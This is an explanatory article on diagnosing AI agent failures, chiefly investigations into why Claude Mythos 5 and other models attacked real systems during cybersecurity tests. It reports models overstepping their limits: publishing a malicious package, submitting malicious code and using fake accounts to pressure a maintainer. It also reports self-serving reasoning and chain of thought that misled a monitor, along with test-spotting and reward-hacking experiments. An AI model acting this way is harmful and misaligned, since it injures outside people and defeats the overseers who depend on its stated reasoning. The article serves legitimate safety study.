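Reruns without the correction are essential because a team may succeed on another attempt by chance. Suppose a team that failed a 50-step task would succeed in 20% of reruns from any step. An engineer who corrects each step once and reruns the team from there would see about ten successes even if none of the corrections had any effect. If the team succeeds in 15 of 20 reruns with a step corrected, but only 4 of 20 without the correction, then correcting that step clearly helps.

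REFLECT, one of the methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp review, uses controls of this kind. It inserts a message that repairs the suspected error and lets the agent continue. It also tries an irrelevant message, and a repair at the wrong step, to check whether any interruption would have helped.

The change must also match the state of the world. If an agent has deleted a file by mistake, correcting the trace does not restore the file. The agent would continue with a history in which the file still exists, although it is missing from the disk, and this mismatch could never arise in a real run. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the engineer has to restart from before it happened.

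Interventions can reveal causes that a reader of the trace would be unlikely to suspect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Since the wording was identical, the difference came from the apparent source.

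For developers, the most useful intervention is a repair that works. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. With these diagnoses, the agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. The diagnoses were therefore useful on average, but they may not always have identified the cause of the failure, because advice about a real mistake can help an agent even if that mistake did not cause the failure.

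## Claude Mythos 5: investigating why a model misbehaved

A trace can show the step at which an AI agent went wrong without showing why the model took that step. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, both investigated why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Two sets of tests

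Both organisations were running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside machines installed it. Three other Claude models got into real systems in separate tests. Anthropic found three of the four incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The search missed the fourth, which staff found in August while gathering records for an outside review. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment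 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

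UK AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when an alert flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the agents themselves. The institute has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

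### Four explanations for one failure

On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. In their reasoning, the models regularly referred to the internet as a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake.

The misconfiguration was certainly a fault. But a fault in the test environment doesn't rule out another in the model, and at least four explanations fitted what Mythos 5 had done:

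- **Honest mistake:** the evidence in front of the model looked simulated.
- **Biased reasoning:** the evidence looked real, but the model interpreted it in whatever way let the task continue.
- **Recklessness:** the model would have carried on even if the target might be real.
- **Pretence:** the model had internally registered that the target was real and wrote the opposite.

Several of these could be true together. Anthropic used four methods to tell them apart.

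### Reading the model's reasoning

Mythos 5 writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, before it acts. Researchers compared this reasoning with the tool outputs the model was responding to. The reasoning described the output as part of a simulation in 72% of cases, and did not address whether the output was real or simulated in 27%. It clearly treated the output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. In one of those, the model wrote that the site's bot protection seemed like a sign of the real internet. At its next step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real site would be wrong, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

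The researchers then showed each output by itself to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. This is strong evidence against an honest mistake, since the same model could interpret the outputs correctly when it saw them one at a time.

The two figures are not fully comparable, because the fresh copies had to answer the question while the agent could ignore it. The agent ignored it in 27% of cases, but its figure stays below 2% even when those cases are excluded. The agent had also been told that it had no internet access, which was a fair reason to doubt the first signs that it did.

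Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how long that excuse stays plausible. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% probability that the internet is real, and each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After ten independent outputs, the probability is 91%. Outputs from one network are not independent, so the probability would rise more slowly, but this run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

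The main weakness of the method is that the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the action, which researchers call the problem of faithfulness. UK AISI found a related gap in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, when it tested whether the model would continue sabotage that was already under way. In runs where the model did continue, and where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning and its visible output diverged in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In those cases, the model reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, so its reasoning revealed more than its output.

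Mythos 5's reasoning was itself misleading. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that checks transcripts after the event, on the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic now accepts that its July report relied too heavily on what Mythos 5 had written about its own beliefs.

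### Asking questions during the run

In the second method, researchers cut off the transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question and collected the model's answers. Around the time Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

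This decline is harder to excuse than the low starting point, because signs that the internet was real kept accumulating and should have raised a careful reader's concern. The figure jumped back to about 40% after software replaced the older part of the run with a summary, a standard way to save space in long tasks. This suggests that the accumulated record of the model's own work contributed to the bias.

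The model's answers also depended on how researchers asked. When they described the answer as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, the model first put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

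A model that contradicts itself like this can't be reporting a settled belief both times. The answers don't show which one, if either, was accurate, and a leading question can produce the answer it suggests. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a different real company, said in 75% of cases that it was authorised to do so. When researchers asked who exactly had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it wasn't authorised. It may have reasoned better when questioned further, or it may have followed the hint. A control question that hinted at the opposite answer would help to distinguish the two.

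### Resampling from edited transcripts

The third method changes what the model sees and measures what it does next. As with teams of agents, researchers continue the run many times with and without one edit and compare how often the behavior occurs. Also as with teams, the restored run can differ from the original. In this investigation, another Claude model often had to invent the results of the agent's actions.

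The most informative edits were to the output just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. Researchers added details, such as genuine-looking certificates, to make the internet look more real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the test stayed at about 45%.

Weakening the model's mistaken belief didn't reduce the attacks, so biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation, and recklessness has to be part of it. But when the researchers added a line stating flatly that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

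In another experiment, researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The message worked best when nothing came after it:

| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. But an older reminder is also further back in the text, and that distance might weaken its effect. A useful comparison would be to follow the reminder with three turns of harmless activity, which should remove the momentum towards the attack but keep the distance the same.

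Resampling is the most convincing of the four methods here because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. It can still mislead, because the inserted text may look out of place and the model may just continue the misconduct already in its transcript. The results are therefore better evidence of how to stop an attack in progress than of why it began.

### The same failure with different faults

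Anthropic applied the same methods to Opus 4.7 and to an internal research model, and found that the three models had attacked real systems for different reasons:

| Model | What its reasoning usually stated | A change that stopped it | A change that had little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | A flat statement that the host is real | Details that made the internet look real |
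| Internal research model | The internet is a complete replica | Starting its reasoning with a statement that the target is real | The name of a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | The target is real but part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access | A record showing that the company was years old |

In the original run, the internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but that single transcript made it look more cautious than it was. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions had the same independent chance of stopping it, the model would have had a 57% chance of continuing after a hundred actions.

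The test had contributed to this incident, because the intended target had shut down automatically and left the model with an impossible task. When researchers changed the instructions to let the model end such a task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

### Reading the model's activations

In the fourth method, Anthropic used two tools to search the model's activations for doubts that the model did not write down. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into a short written description. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

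When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the template lens detected signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the NLA descriptions suggested it was real. Of 2,430 answers in which the model had said its actions were harmless, 103 (4%) had NLA descriptions that repeatedly referred to the model as rationalising its behaviour.

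Like any measuring instrument, these tools need a known false-alarm rate. The template lens has a control, but its signal was only 1.4 times as common in the suspicious text as in the control, so any one reading is weak evidence. For the NLA, the most useful comparison would be how often it describes a simulated environment as real. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether 44 of 234 is high.

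An NLA can also make things up, because it is itself a kind of language model. The references to rationalising in its output may also have an innocent explanation. Mythos 5 was writing an argument that its target was simulated, so "building a justification" may merely describe that argument. Anthropic calls the evidence of pretence weakly suggestive and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

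### A revised diagnosis and no single cause

Anthropic revised its diagnosis in stages. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as the two main problems, but left open whether the models had worked out that the internet was real. The September assessment concluded that the problems were biased reasoning and recklessness. The misconfiguration is still part of the explanation, because a sealed network would have prevented the harm even with the same model.

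Anthropic then looked for the source of the bias in the records of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of episodes early in this stage and 2.0% late in it. The rate should have risen if the rewards had been reinforcing such reasoning.

A small group of tasks on mock websites was a closer match. Some of these tasks had no valid solution, and the model sometimes guessed passwords or made up data, reasoning that this was acceptable because nothing was real. This happened in about 0.025% of all episodes. These episodes are a plausible source of the behaviour, but they became less common during training. Late in its own training, the better-behaved Claude Opus 5 acted this way slightly more often than Mythos 5.

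Biased reasoning doesn't fully account for the harm either. Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke it, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, better than several older models. Yet it took severely harmful actions in 82% of simulated capture-the-flag runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6, which had a worse bias score. Differences in recklessness or ability could explain this, as could differences between the two tests.

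The clearest result came from retraining. Anthropic had prepared some tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out when training the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a broader set of such tasks. The copy's average bias score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

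Anthropic now considers leaving these tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The experiment is more direct evidence that the new training helps than that the omission contributed to the problem. The new training could help even if the omission had played no part, and it used more kinds of task than Anthropic had originally removed.

In another experiment, researchers caused the fault on purpose by training a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In a simulation based on the OpenAI incident, that model attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models did so. Flawed training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment can't show that it did so in Mythos 5, and the investigation found no single root cause.

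### UK AISI's replays

UK AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on 23 October. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 had been working from just before it submitted the malicious code, adding up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the attack would have real consequences. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

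With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing one. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

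Five of the six other models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. But the result depends on how the question is worded. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In the most common one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. Another was that the date, 2026, was suspicious, although it was correct. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, and all of them supported the conclusion that let it continue. However,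 because the maintainer was real, bad arguments for that conclusion would have been easier to overlook.

The main findings of both investigations were that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in favour of continuing, that its statements about harm did not control its actions, and that it became more convinced that it was in a simulation as the attack went on. UK AISI had another model, Opus 5, judge whether new evidence justified this growing confidence. Opus 5 concluded that the evidence counted against a simulation in 18 of 25 runs and supported it in only one.

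The two experiments seem to differ on how easily the model could be stopped. A plain statement of reality stopped it in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 clarifications had no effect in UK AISI's. The position of the text may explain much of this difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, whereas UK AISI put its clarifications in a long summary that the model had to keep applying over as many as 50 turns. Anthropic's reminders also lost much of their effect within three turns.

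### Better training or better test-spotting

Newer Claude models behaved much better in both organisations' simulations:

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The columns measure different things. Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity, and the AI program running its test tried to provoke bad behaviour. The size of any one figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but Mythos 5 stands out in both columns.

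XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree about the reason for the improvement. Anthropic attributes much of it to changes in training, citing the retraining experiment. UK AISI's researchers think the newer models may simply be better at recognising alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often.

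The retraining experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because training could also make a model better at spotting tests. Researchers would need to compare how often the two versions noticed the test, or change only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. For now, Järviniemi and colleagues are right that nobody can confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Another kind of suspicion distorts the results in the opposite direction, because a model that correctly concludes that its target is simulated may attack more readily than it would in reality. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only when its reasoning treated the environment or the people in it as fake. Dismissing such attacks would still be risky, because models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. OpenAI has reported signs of this in 0.76% of its internal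 traffic from real use.

Anthropic and UK AISI have given transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's agreement also lets METR question staff about confidential matters, initially for eight weeks. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI has reported any findings from METR, and UK AISI's paper describes the review as still to come. An outside account would be valuable, since the two investigators are Anthropic, which trained the model, and UK AISI, which gave it internet access.

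### Whether a network has parts to blame

These findings all concern the behaviour of the whole model. A technician diagnosing a circuit can identify a faulty component, such as an adder. The obvious counterpart in a neural network is a neuron, a small unit that computes one number from many inputs. But most researchers have thought that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which would make it a poor component for diagnosis.

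Two publications from late 2026 challenge that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November), Anthropic researchers report that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

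If these results hold for large models, engineers could at least list a model's parts and describe what each one does. They still wouldn't know what each part should do, as they would from a circuit's design. A neuron that responds to signs of a simulation may be working correctly, and the fault may lie in how much weight thousands of other neurons give to its output. To blame a neuron for the attack, researchers would have to change its activity and see whether the attack stopped. Neither investigation of Mythos 5 reports such an experiment.

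The investigators instead attributed the misbehavior to components they could replace, such as training tasks, instructions and network settings. This choice is reasonable because Anthropic can remove a flawed training task much more easily than it can repair a neuron.

### Clinical names for AI failures

Some researchers prefer to classify AI failures the way physicians classify illnesses. The most elaborate proposal is *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami. It is modelled on psychiatric manuals and describes 32 disorders, from failures of knowledge to failures of values. For each disorder, it lists diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human counterpart and possible remedies. Watson and Hessami present the human conditions as analogies and do not claim that AI systems are conscious or literally ill.

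Such names can be useful before anyone understands the cause. Physicians recognised many diseases by their symptoms long before they could explain them. A shared name would also help two laboratories notice they had seen the same problem. Both investigations of Mythos 5 have already borrowed the term "motivated reasoning" from psychology. By September, Anthropic had replaced it with "biased reasoning", which describes the pattern without implying a motive. UK AISI kept the original term but suggested that the "motivation" was probably just to complete the task.

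The human counterpart can bring in untested assumptions. For example, a person who rationalises usually has some awareness of the truth, but the activation tools did not establish whether Mythos 5 had anything similar. The catalogue may also become outdated quickly, since AI models change much faster than human bodies. Within months, Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with a model that behaved very differently.

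A more serious test for any such category is whether it predicts which remedy will work. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 each attacked a real company during an exercise, so a manual based on symptoms could easily put them under one heading. A clear statement that the target was real stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package, but Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its target was real and attacked anyway.
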